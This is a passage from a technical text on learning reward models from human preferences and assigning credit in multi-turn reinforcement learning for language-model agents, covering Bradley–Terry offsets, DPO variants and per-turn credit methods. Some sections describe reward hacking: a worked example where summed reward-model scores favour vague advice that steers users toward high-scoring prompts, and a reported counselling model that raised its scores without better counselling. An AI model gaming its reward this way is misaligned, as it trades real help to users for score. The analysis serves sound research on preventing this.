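In the examples so far, a developer wrote the reward by hand, which works when a program can check the result, as with a bug fix. For qualities such as helpfulness or tone, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then use its score as the reward.

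According to *MUSIC* (2025), widely used preference datasets consist mainly of single-turn pairs or of conversations that differ only in the last turn. When a developer trains a reward model on such data and adds up its scores over a whole conversation, the total can include unintended bonuses.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, it sets

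P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the choices as well as 102 and 101. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same prompt-dependent constant to both scores leaves this probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine r(x, y) only up to an offset f(x), which can differ between prompts.

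The offset f(x) is harmless for a single answer, like the state bonus f(s) discussed earlier. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x), and prove that equivalent rewards have the same best policy in single-turn training. In GRPO, all answers in a group share the same prompt, so subtracting the group mean removes f(x) before the update.

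*ResponseRank* (2025) states that comparisons fix the scores up to one common constant only if they link all the items together. When people compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so these constants will not be random and may well vary with the topic or the user's mood, but the training loss does not correct them.

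A developer can set the offsets by convention. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that shifted the scores to average zero for every prompt, in order to reduce variance. Over several turns, this convention amounts to assuming that all prompts are equally good places for a conversation to be.

Another option is to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, and recommends them because they tend to involve larger differences in quality. They would also determine how rewards for different prompts relate to one another. An unknown constant shared by all prompts would remain, and it would still favour longer or shorter conversations. People would have to make odd judgements, such as whether a good reply to a complaint is better than a fair reply to a request for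 a poem.

### How an offset rewards steering

In a conversation, later prompts depend on earlier answers. Suppose a user reports a bug, and the assistant can supply a correct patch or give vague advice. The user then asks for a test if given the patch, or sends more details if given vague advice. The best available reply to either follow-up is worth 0.8 before any offset. The reward model happens to have an offset of 0 for requests for a test and +1 for messages with more details.

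| First reply | Its score | Best second reply | Offset of second prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Vague advice | 0.4 | 0.8 | +1.0 | 2.2 |

Single-turn training correctly selects the patch at the first prompt and the best reply at each second prompt. Training on the total reward instead selects vague advice at the first prompt, because that brings the user back with the kind of message that the reward model scores highly. The two methods optimize different objectives, and their choices diverge once the second offset exceeds the first by more than 0.6.

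More comparisons of the same kind would not expose the problem, because the offset doesn't change the probability the reward model assigns to any choice. Subtracting a group mean doesn't help either, because attempts in a multi-turn group share the first prompt but not the second, so the attempts that steered the user keep their extra point. Only the offset of the first prompt is harmless, because the assistant does not choose that prompt.

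### Choices based on reward or on regret

The example assumes that a score measures the quality of one reply and that a conversation's quality is the sum of its replies' scores. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) question that assumption in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They compare two models of how people choose between two segments of behaviour, each one or more steps long.

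In the partial-return model, people compare the rewards collected within each segment:

P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(sum of rewards in segment 1 − sum of rewards in segment 2)

In the regret model, people compare how far each segment fell short of the best possible decisions. With A*(s, a) for the advantage under the best policy, which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other,

P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(sum of A* in segment 1 − sum of A* in segment 2)

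The two models can disagree about a single step of the bug example. Running the tests gives a reward of 0 and patching at once gives 0.6 on average, so a person who judges by expected reward prefers running the tests 35% of the time. Running the tests has an advantage of 0 and patching at once has an advantage of −0.2, so a person who judges by regret prefers running the tests 55% of the time. Knox and colleagues illustrate the same point with two paths in a task where each step has a reward of −1. Both paths have a partial return of −2, but one is optimal and the other has a regret of 4. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each path half the time, while most people would presumably pick the optimal one.

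The models coincide under three conditions. When transitions are deterministic, the regret of a segment is

V*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V*(last state)]

If both segments also start in the same state, the first term cancels in the comparison. If both end where the task ends, the last values are zero. When both conditions hold, only the rewards are left. Two complete answers to one prompt meet both conditions if the conversation stops there, but two replies in the middle of a conversation fail the second because what the user says next still matters.

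Suppose people choose by regret but the developer fits the partial-return formula. The code is the same as if people chose by partial return, but the fitted function approximates A* instead of the reward. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact A* as a reward preserves the best policies. Using A* this way is potential-based shaping with the ideal potential V*, so the highest score in every state is 0 and the agent can always take the top-scoring action.

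Using A* as the reward also makes the best choice independent of the discount factor. Under the task reward, testing first is best only when γ is above 0.75, but under A* it returns 0 and patching immediately returns −0.2 at every γ.

### Tests in gridworlds

A learned function only approximates A*, so its highest value in a state may not be 0. Knox and colleagues show that this error can create a bias toward or against ending an episode. As in DERAIL, comparisons of equal-length segments do not determine the constant added to every score. If some loop (a path that returns to its starting state) has a positive total score, an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when it should continue.

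They tested this on 90 small gridworlds, with 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, segments of one or two steps, and preferences with or without noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, one agent took the action that the learned function scored highest in each state, which amounts to γ = 0. The other treated the scores as rewards and maximised their sum. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

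Summing the scores made no difference to performance in 93% of the runs. This is reassuring for small gridworlds, but the cause of the loop totals is unknown, and a developer could not rely on their sign being favorable. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias for or against termination often results.

They also tried two corrections. Shifting the scores so that the top action in every state gets 0 removed all differences between the agents. Adding steps from the absorbing state to the comparisons moved the top scores closer to 0, but not all the way. They recommend the second correction and advise against the first, because the shift is safe only if people choose by regret.

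The bug example shows why. If people judge by immediate reward, the scores are 0 for running the tests, 0.6 for patching at once and 0.8 for patching after the tests. Testing first correctly wins, with a total of 0.8 against 0.6. After the shift, the scores are −0.6, 0 and 0, so patching at once wins, with a total of 0 against −0.6.

All the preferences in these experiments were synthetic, generated by the regret model, so the results show what follows if people choose by regret. The evidence that they do comes from Knox et al. (2022), who found that the regret model predicted a set of human choices better than partial return did.

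### Were chat models trained on an advantage function?

Knox and colleagues apply the argument to ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other chat models of the time. Developers fitted a reward model to choices between single replies, then trained the chat model to maximise the score of each reply on its own. In a multi-turn conversation, that amounts to setting γ = 0.

If the scores are rewards, ignoring later rewards is hard to justify because it can change the best policy. The discount factor γ has no effect on one-step segments, so every γ gives the same fitted function. A developer who later wants to train over whole conversations therefore has to choose γ without guidance from the comparisons.

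If people choose by regret, the function fitted to their preferences is an advantage function. It already includes the later consequences of each reply, so maximising it one reply at a time is correct. The code and the resulting model are the same whether the function is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. The interpretation matters only when someone reuses the scores, for example by adding them up over a conversation.

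Under the regret reading, people who compare replies must judge how each reply affects the rest of the conversation, which is difficult. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better than answering, but a person who sees only the two replies cannot know what the user would say or how well the chatbot would use it, and so can at best guess the regret. Real scores probably mix immediate quality with a rough estimate of consequences, in which case neither adding them up over turns nor maximising them one at a time is exactly right.

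### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual single-turn objective, which subtracts a charge for drifting away from a reference model π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here KL measures the drift and β sets its price. The best policy has a known form:

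π*(y∣x) = π_ref(y∣x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It takes the reference model's probabilities, raises those of high-scoring answers, and divides by Z(x) so that they add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers, which is impractical. But solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y∣x)/π_ref(y∣x)] + β log Z(x)

and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. When this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula for two answers to the same prompt, β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels. The loss for a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ is then

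−log σ(β log[π(y₁∣x)/π_ref(y₁∣x)] − β log[π(y₂∣x)/π_ref(y₂∣x)])

which contains only probabilities that the two models can compute.

For example, if two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, reference probabilities of 0.5 each, and β = 1, then Z is about 1.86 and the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The log ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, as the rewards do. Adding 5 to both rewards multiplies Z by e⁵ and leaves the policy unchanged. The term β log Z(x) plays the same role as the offset f(x) and cancels for the same reason.

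### Whether the term cancels over several turns

Two papers from 2024 reach opposite conclusions about longer sequences. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again with each token as a step. Let V*(s) be the best achievable value of state s, drift charge included. The best policy then satisfies

β log[π*(a∣s)/π_ref(a∣s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where s′ is the text after the new token. The right-hand side is the reward plus a shaping term with potential V*. Over a complete answer the values in the middle cancel and the last one is zero, which gives

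sum of rewards = V*(s₀) + sum of β log[π*/π_ref]

Two answers to the same prompt share the initial state's optimal value, V*(s₀), so it cancels when they are compared. This leaves the usual DPO loss, which can now be interpreted token by token. The class of equivalent rewards grows accordingly, from rewards that differ by a function of the prompt, f(x), to rewards that differ by potential-based shaping.

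The supporting experiments all concern single answers. In one example, a model trained with DPO to summarise posts gave low scores to the tokens that misstated a salary and a job title, although its training data compared only whole summaries. Rafailov and colleagues named conversations and agents as promising directions but did not test them.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the cancellation fails over several turns. Applying the single-turn formula at each turn yields a term β log Z(s) for every state in a trajectory. Two trajectories from the same starting point soon pass through different states, so these terms do not cancel.

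What separates the two positions is whether the next state is fully determined by the current state and action. If it is, the values cancel along each trajectory, over turns just as over tokens. Shi and colleagues' objection is then too strong, because it uses the formula for a single step, in which a state's term has no later value to cancel against. If the user or tool can reply in different ways, the best policy depends on the average of V*(s′) over possible replies, while the trajectory contains only one of them. The sum of rewards then has an extra part:

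sum over turns of [V*(state that followed) − average V* over the states that could have followed]

This part measures luck, and two trajectories seldom have equal luck.

Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question. Half the time the user's answer helps and the value rises to 1.0; otherwise it falls to 0.2. The average is 0.6, so a helpful answer adds 0.4 and an unhelpful one subtracts 0.4. When DPO compares the two conversations, the question's log ratio cancels because the question is the same in both. DPO therefore attributes the full difference of 0.8 to what the assistant wrote afterwards, and lowers the probability of the reply that followed the unhelpful answer, even if no better reply existed.

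Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*. They note that methods based on A* treat every recorded segment as if the best policy had produced it, even though a poor policy sometimes reaches a good state by chance. Actual regret depends on the policy the agent was following, so they label each segment with that policy. Their method did better than earlier ones on simulated robot tasks, but they did not test it on language models.

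Some developers keep the simple loss by assuming that the environment is deterministic. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this assumption for software engineering, where the environment's replies are the results of running code. The approximation is reasonable if the same command on the same files gives the same output, but it would be poor for conversations with people.

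### DMPO

Shi and colleagues' own method, DMPO, changes the drift penalty. It compares how often the two models visit each state-action pair, instead of comparing their probabilities in each state. The solution then has a single Z for all states and actions. A trajectory with more turns still contributes more copies of log Z, so DMPO also divides each trajectory's discounted sum by the total of its discount weights, which makes Z cancel.

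The result is a DPO loss in which turn t of a T-turn trajectory has the weight

γᵗ(1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γᵀ)

With γ = 0.9 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. As γ approaches 0, only the first turn counts. Dividing by length also changes what a preference means, because it is now assumed to reflect the average reward per turn instead of the total. Shi and colleagues concede that no loss of this kind can optimise the original objective exactly in a changing multi-turn environment, but present DMPO as a good approximation.

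The 2024 results cover two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. With low-quality losing trajectories, many full of repeated actions, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO did better with both models on familiar types of ALFWorld tasks. The next table gives average rewards for Llama 2 with better losing trajectories. It includes ETO, an earlier method that applies the DPO loss to new attempts in several rounds.

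| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert attempts | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

The gains more likely come from the weighting and the length correction than from repairing the cancellation. Shi and colleagues define the next state as a function of the current state and action, and under that definition plain DPO over whole trajectories already has the right form. DPO's performance also fell quickly as the losing trajectories grew longer, while DMPO's held up, which is consistent with this explanation.

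### Learning from whole conversations

Comparing whole conversations avoids the offset problem. When two conversations start from the same prompt, comparing them leaves only that prompt's offset undetermined, and the assistant cannot influence that offset. The comparison also reflects what happened after each reply.

Lang and colleagues trained a teacher model to guide a simulated student through a topic. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, supplied the preferences by comparing complete lessons. As a baseline, they had a model compare pairs of single replies and told it to consider the effect on the whole conversation. For each version, they then trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way. Gemini Ultra preferred the conversation-level version 55% of the time when the teacher had 770 million parameters and 82% of the time when it had 3 billion.

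A second baseline continued the conversation to its end after each of two candidate replies and compared the outcomes. Although this gave it good information about consequences, it still lost to the conversation-level version, about 41% to 59%, according to a smaller judge model. Lang and colleagues suggest that these estimates become outdated as training changes the policy. A reply that was risky for the old teacher may be a good choice for the new one, which handles the student's reaction better.

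Their main method, MTPO, does not use a Bradley–Terry score. Instead, the current policy competes against itself, with the aim of finding a policy whose conversations the judge prefers to those of any other policy. A variant of MTPO beat the conversation-level reward model in 86% of comparisons at the larger size. Because a language model generated all the preferences, the results show how well each method matches that model's preferences, which may differ from what helps human students.

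Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, keep the DPO idea and still allow unpredictable users. Their method, REFUEL, picks a turn in a conversation, samples two different replies there and continues both conversations to the end with the current policy. A reward model scores the two complete conversations. Training then adjusts the policy until

(1/η) · (log ratio of reply 1 − log ratio of reply 2) = score of conversation 1 − score of conversation 2

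where each log ratio compares the new policy with the current one and η sets the step size. The two replies share their history, so Z cancels at that turn. Luck in the later turns makes the right-hand side noisy but leaves its average correct, since the average is exactly the difference in action value between the two replies. REFUEL thus needs no assumption of determinism. It needs the ability to return to an earlier point and continue differently, which is easy with a simulated user and usually impossible with a real one.

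Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in conversations of up to five turns, with a larger Llama model playing the user. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's reply over the untrained version's. REFUEL builds on the single-turn method REBEL.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn only, recorded histories | 51.2 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
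| DPO, last turn only, own histories | 56.8 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL, last turn only, own histories | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, all turns, recorded histories | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, all turns, own histories | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, for comparison | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

DPO benefited greatly from training on conversations that the model itself had produced. When trained on recorded histories, it learned to answer in situations that its own earlier replies would not have created. REFUEL did slightly worse on the first turn and better on later ones, as expected of a method that values later turns. It overtook the much larger model on the fourth and fifth turns but not on average. Each figure comes from 500 conversations, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

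In a second experiment, the user's questions came from a fixed list, so the model's answers could not influence them. REFUEL still scored highest, with 79.6% against 73.4% for the next best method on the same kind of tasks. Some of its advantage must therefore come from handling its own earlier replies better.

### Work since 2025

*MUSIC* supplements the reward model's training data with pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. The resulting reward model agreed more often with strong language-model judges on multi-turn tasks and kept its accuracy on single-turn ones. The added pairs should help a reward model recognise a good conversation, but these results don't show whether its scores are comparable across different prompts.

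*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) returns to training on one reply at a time and changes the reward to make this valid for whole conversations. The method, IterPO, records complete conversations and fits a model to predict the discounted reward that followed each reply. This prediction estimates the reply's action value Q under the current policy, and ordinary single-turn GRPO uses it as the reward. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's expected Q is at least as high as the current policy's in every state, the new policy does at least as well over the whole conversation.

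In the bug example, Q is 0.6 for patching immediately and 0.8 for running the tests, so even single-turn training on Q favors running the tests. This is close to the regret interpretation of chat models, except that the long-term value comes from recorded outcomes instead of people's guesses. An offset in Q would be harmless, because GRPO compares only replies to the same history and never adds scores across turns.

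The predictions hold for the policy that produced the recordings. If that policy makes poor use of test output and succeeds only half the time after testing, Q for running the tests is 0.5 and training discourages running them. IterPO therefore alternates between collecting conversations and retraining. But a policy that has stopped testing produces no new evidence about testing, so Jiang and colleagues suggest deliberately varying the assistant's style while collecting data. In six simulated negotiation tasks, IterPO outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn baselines over several rounds. It needs no simulated user during training, which is an advantage for companies that can record real conversations.

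A model can still exploit a learned reward when it is trained over several turns. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences between replies. In one experiment, the counselling model held multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, and its reward was the mean score of its replies. It learned to raise the score in ways that did not improve the counselling.

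If a constant is added to every score, taking the mean over turns removes the resulting incentive to prolong the conversation, but the model still has an incentive to steer toward prompts with higher offsets. In the two-turn example, the mean is 0.9 for the patch and 1.1 for the vague advice, so the vague advice still scores higher, as it does with totals. Baldo and colleagues did not measure prompt-dependent offsets, and they found similar exploitation in single-turn training, where offsets have no effect, so their result cannot show how much steering contributes. A direct test would add a known offset to the scores for some follow-up prompts and check whether the trained model brings those prompts about more often.

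## Credit per trajectory, per turn and per token

In single-step training, one action earns the whole score, so there is no credit to divide. When an agent acts twenty times before it is scored, the developer has to choose how much of the score to assign to each turn and to each token within a turn. GRPO gives every reply in an attempt the same number, while IterPO gives each reply its own estimate of the reward that followed it.

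### Why different weights give the same average update

The probability P(τ) of an attempt τ is, as before, the product over turns of the agent's factor π(aₜ∣hₜ) and the environment's factor P(oₜ∣hₜ, aₜ), where hₜ is the history before turn t. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so with γ = 1

∇J = E[ G · ∇log P(τ) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's factors drop out because they do not depend on the model's parameters:

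∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ∣hₜ) · G ]

In this form every action gets the whole return G as its weight. Other weights work equally well on average, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. If training raises some of them, others must fall by the same total, so

E[ ∇log π(aₜ∣hₜ) ∣ hₜ ] = Σₐ ∇π(a∣hₜ) = 0

A developer can therefore add or subtract any number from an action's weight if that number was fixed before the agent chose the action. Rewards from earlier turns are fixed by then, so the developer can drop them and weight the action by the remaining return. An estimate of the value V(hₜ) is also fixed, so the developer can subtract it. Replacing the remaining return with its average for that history and action gives Q(hₜ, aₜ) − V(hₜ), the exact advantage.

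Suppose each attempt begins with an unrelated bug, which the coding agent fixes half the time for a reward of 1. The agent then either tests first or patches at once, with equal probability. The table shows how strongly one attempt pushes the agent towards testing first. The last column gives the number of attempts needed for the standard error to fall to half the average push.

| Weight on the choice | Average push | Standard deviation | Attempts needed |
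|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return, including the earlier bug | 0.05 | 0.69 | 756 |
| Return still to come | 0.05 | 0.42 | 276 |
| Return still to come minus 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 80 |
| Exact advantage | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

The noise vanishes in the last row only because the two choices are equally likely, but exact advantages usually reduce it a great deal.

Giving every token its turn's advantage also has the same expected effect as giving each token its own advantage. This is because a token's action value is the average of the turn's action value over the ways the turn might continue.

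These are all differences in the update, but the equivalence has limits, and one is bias in the value estimates. A wrong estimate adds no bias when it is only subtracted from the real outcome, but it does when it replaces that outcome. If a critic values the "tests run" state at 0.5 instead of 0.8, and credit for testing is that estimate minus 0.7, testing gets −0.2 instead of +0.1 and training discourages it.

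In a group of N attempts, including an attempt's own score in the group mean also shrinks the average update to (N − 1)/N of its size, or 7/8 for a group of eight (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *ProCredit*). Dividing by the group's spread has larger effects, which the next section covers. When γ is below 1, standard code also omits the weight γᵗ, as explained in the section on discounting. PPO can limit update size per token or per turn, which breaks the equivalence once the limit takes effect.

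### One number for the whole attempt

GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. For each task, this advantage has the right direction on average, but each turn's weight also depends on luck in all the other turns. The noise is considerable even with a single choice. In groups with four attempts at each plan, patching at once, the worse plan, succeeds more often than testing first about 15% of the time, and the update then favours it. The two plans succeed equally often in another 25% of groups.

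Ma and colleagues list three problems with using one final score. If all attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A failed attempt that did half the work gets the same advantage as one that did none. And a turn that changed something gets the same advantage as a turn that only looked something up.

Zhang collects 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and sorts them by which unit receives credit and how that credit is estimated. Of the 56 core methods, 31 address agents or mixed settings. Zhang describes credit assignment for agents as two nested problems, finding which turn mattered and which tokens mattered within that turn.

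### Turns as actions

Turn-PPO (Li et al., 2025) assigns credit per turn. It treats each complete response as one action, and its critic estimates a value once per turn, before the response. An attempt with 20 turns of 500 tokens therefore needs 20 value estimates, instead of the 10,000 needed with one estimate per token.

PPO methods usually turn these estimates into advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). For each step, the code computes the surprise

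δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

and then adds up later surprises with shrinking weights, A = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … With λ = 0, credit depends entirely on the critic's next estimate. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, it is the actual return minus V(hₜ), so the critic's later errors cancel. Take the critic that values the "tests run" state at 0.5. With γ = 1, testing gets −0.2 on average at λ = 0, but +0.085 at λ = 0.95 and the correct +0.1 at λ = 1. Lower λ means less noise and more dependence on the critic.

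Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate values at both levels. Their critic has one output for turns and another for tokens. The weight on token j of turn k is

A = (turn advantage) + α · (token advantage − average token advantage in that turn)

The turn advantage sets the level of credit for the whole response, and the centred second part only shifts credit among the response's tokens. The table compares this method with others by the percentage of tasks solved on Sokoban, which a 3-billion-parameter vision model played, and on ScienceWorld, where a 7-billion-parameter model carried out text-based science tasks.

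| Method | Unit of credit | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Attempt | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | Attempt and shared states | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| PPO, values across turns | Token | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | Turn | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | Turn and token | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Switching from per-token to per-turn credit makes a much larger difference here than switching from per-turn credit to a combination of both. Chen and colleagues repeated the Sokoban evaluation with three random seeds but did not repeat the training, so small differences could be due to chance.

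An ablation on WebShop complicates any claim that turns are the better unit of credit. It varied both the credit given to a 1.5-billion-parameter agent and the critic's training targets.

| Credit for the agent | Critic trained on turns and tokens | Critic trained on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 67.4 | 44.8 |
| Turn | 59.8 | 68.0 |
| Turn + 3 × token | 55.0 | – |
| Turn + 3 × centred token | 72.8 | – |

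Token credit works better than turn credit with one critic and much worse with the other. With exact values the two would agree on average, so the difference probably comes from the quality of the critic's estimates. Yet a critic that kept only 2 of the original 28 layers produced better agents than the full-depth critic in both ALFWorld and WebShop, and cut the critic's computing time by about 87% and 91% respectively.

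Chen and colleagues set γ and λ to 1 for tokens, so each token's advantage is the final return minus the critic's estimate at that token. Plain addition fails because it counts that noisy return three extra times. Centring removes the return, which is the same for every token in the response. The remainder depends only on how the critic's estimate changes over the response, so credit within a turn is only as accurate as the critic.

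### Comparing attempts at shared states

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no critic. It finds moments across attempts at one task when the environment was in the same state, and compares what happened next. Suppose four attempts reach the same test output. Three then patch one file and succeed, and one patches another file and fails. The average return, 0.75, serves as an estimate of the shared state's value, so the three good patches get +0.25 each and the bad one gets −0.75, before rescaling. GiGPO adds these step-level advantages to each attempt's overall advantage.

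GiGPO depends on states recurring across attempts. In ALFWorld, the same rooms and objects recur often, and Chen and colleagues cite results for a 7-billion-parameter model in which GiGPO solved 90.2% of tasks and GRPO solved 77.6%. In web research, two attempts rarely read the same pages in the same order, and GiGPO did worse than GRPO. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.7% for GiGPO against 30.0% for GRPO with a small model, and 33.0% against 36.4% with a larger one.

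*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) joins all attempts at a task into one graph of states and credits each action as a move between two nodes. It reports success-rate gains over GRPO of up to 14.4% on WebShop and 22.2% on ALFWorld.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) matches similar actions instead of identical states. In search tasks, two queries are similar if they retrieve largely the same documents. When the context fills up, the agent writes a summary that cites the earlier turns it found important. In a successful attempt, cited turns get extra weight, unless a failed attempt also cites a matching turn. The extra weight is larger if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn. Turns can get a stronger penalty if they are cited at least twice and only by failed attempts. These checks stop an agent from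 gaining by citing every turn.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, Yin and colleagues beat the strongest baseline by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions. The equivalence above does not cover these weights because they depend on citations made after the turns they affect.

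Zhang's survey gives conditions under which such comparisons measure an action's real effect. If the experimenter restores exactly the same state, tries two actions and continues in the same way after each, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Matching only the text is not enough, because hidden state can still differ. Suppose the recorded agent used one command when a hidden coin landed heads and a second command when it landed tails, and every recorded attempt succeeded. The first command may always work while the second works only on tails, or the second may always work while the first works only on heads. Both explanations fit the records, but they imply different answers about which command is better.

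An agent that trains on its own fresh attempts largely avoids this problem, because it chooses actions from the history it can see, so its actions cannot depend on a hidden coin. The risk is greater when the data come from a person or system that could see more than the agent does.

### Credit at tool calls

Another approach is to score individual turns. In MT-GRPO, a 2025 method by Wei and colleagues, the developer writes each turn's reward by hand. Ma and colleagues object that developers have to redesign such rewards for every environment.

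TRACE obtains turn scores automatically for search agents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how likely the correct answer would be, given everything the agent has read so far. This resembles the potential in TIPS. Let ℓₖ be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after k tool calls. The remaining gap is dₖ = 0.1 − ℓₖ, and a tool call earns

δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

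A search that shrinks the gap from 2 to 1 receives a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, and so does one that shrinks it from 1 to 0.5. A search that leaves the gap unchanged receives 0. The credits telescope, so ten redundant searches add nothing to the total.

A search may return only links, so the agent doesn't see the evidence until it opens one. TRACE therefore averages each turn's credit with that of the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If the three credits are 0, 0.69 and 0, the search gets about 0.23. TRACE then adds one fifth of the turn's score to the usual GRPO advantage. Turns near the end of an attempt also get an extra share of the final outcome.

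| Training of Qwen3 models | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B, four test sets | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B, four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Tao and colleagues note that each of their ablations is a single training run. On the 4B model, crediting the raw change in log-probability scored 32.4, between GRPO and the log-ratio version. As the weight of the turn scores increased, the result rose from 33.6 to 35.6, then fell to 31.1. Spreading credit over too many later turns gave a score of 28.9, below GRPO.

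Unlike TIPS, TRACE does not subtract its turn scores at the end, so it slightly changes the objective, unlike the methods above that change only the noise. The small weight on turn scores limits this change. TRACE also needs a short, known answer, which a bug report or an open-ended request does not have.

### ProCredit

Ma and colleagues use the tests that decide success to measure progress along the way. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, each task comes with executable checks on the final state. ProCredit reruns the checks after every turn during training. Progress Φ is the share of checks that pass, and the reward for a turn is

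rₜ = c(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with c = 0.5

A turn that only reads information earns 0, and a turn that undoes earlier work earns a negative reward. If no checks pass at the start and the final outcome R is 1 or 0, the attempt's score is R + cΦ, where Φ is measured at the end of the attempt.

The training weight for a turn is the GRPO advantage of the attempt's score plus a turn-level term. That term is the return from that turn onward, minus the average of these returns over all turns of all attempts at the task.

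Ma and colleagues illustrate the rule with a request to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others, "Gym" and "Work". In attempt A, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. In attempt B, it leaves the Work alarm on. In attempt C, it makes all three changes.

| Attempt | Turn | Checks passed | Reward | Return still to come | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
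| A | Read the list | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.44 |
| A | Declare completion | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.44 |
| B | Read the list | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| B | Move the wake-up alarm | 1 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| B | Switch off Gym | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.85 |
| B | Declare completion | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.02 |
| C | Read the list | 0 of 3 | 0 | 1.50 | +1.96 |
| C | Move the wake-up alarm | 1 of 3 | 0.17 | 1.50 | +1.96 |
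| C | Switch off Gym | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 1.33 | +1.80 |
| C | Switch off Work | 3 of 3 | 0.17 | 1.17 | +1.63 |
| C | Declare completion | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.46 |

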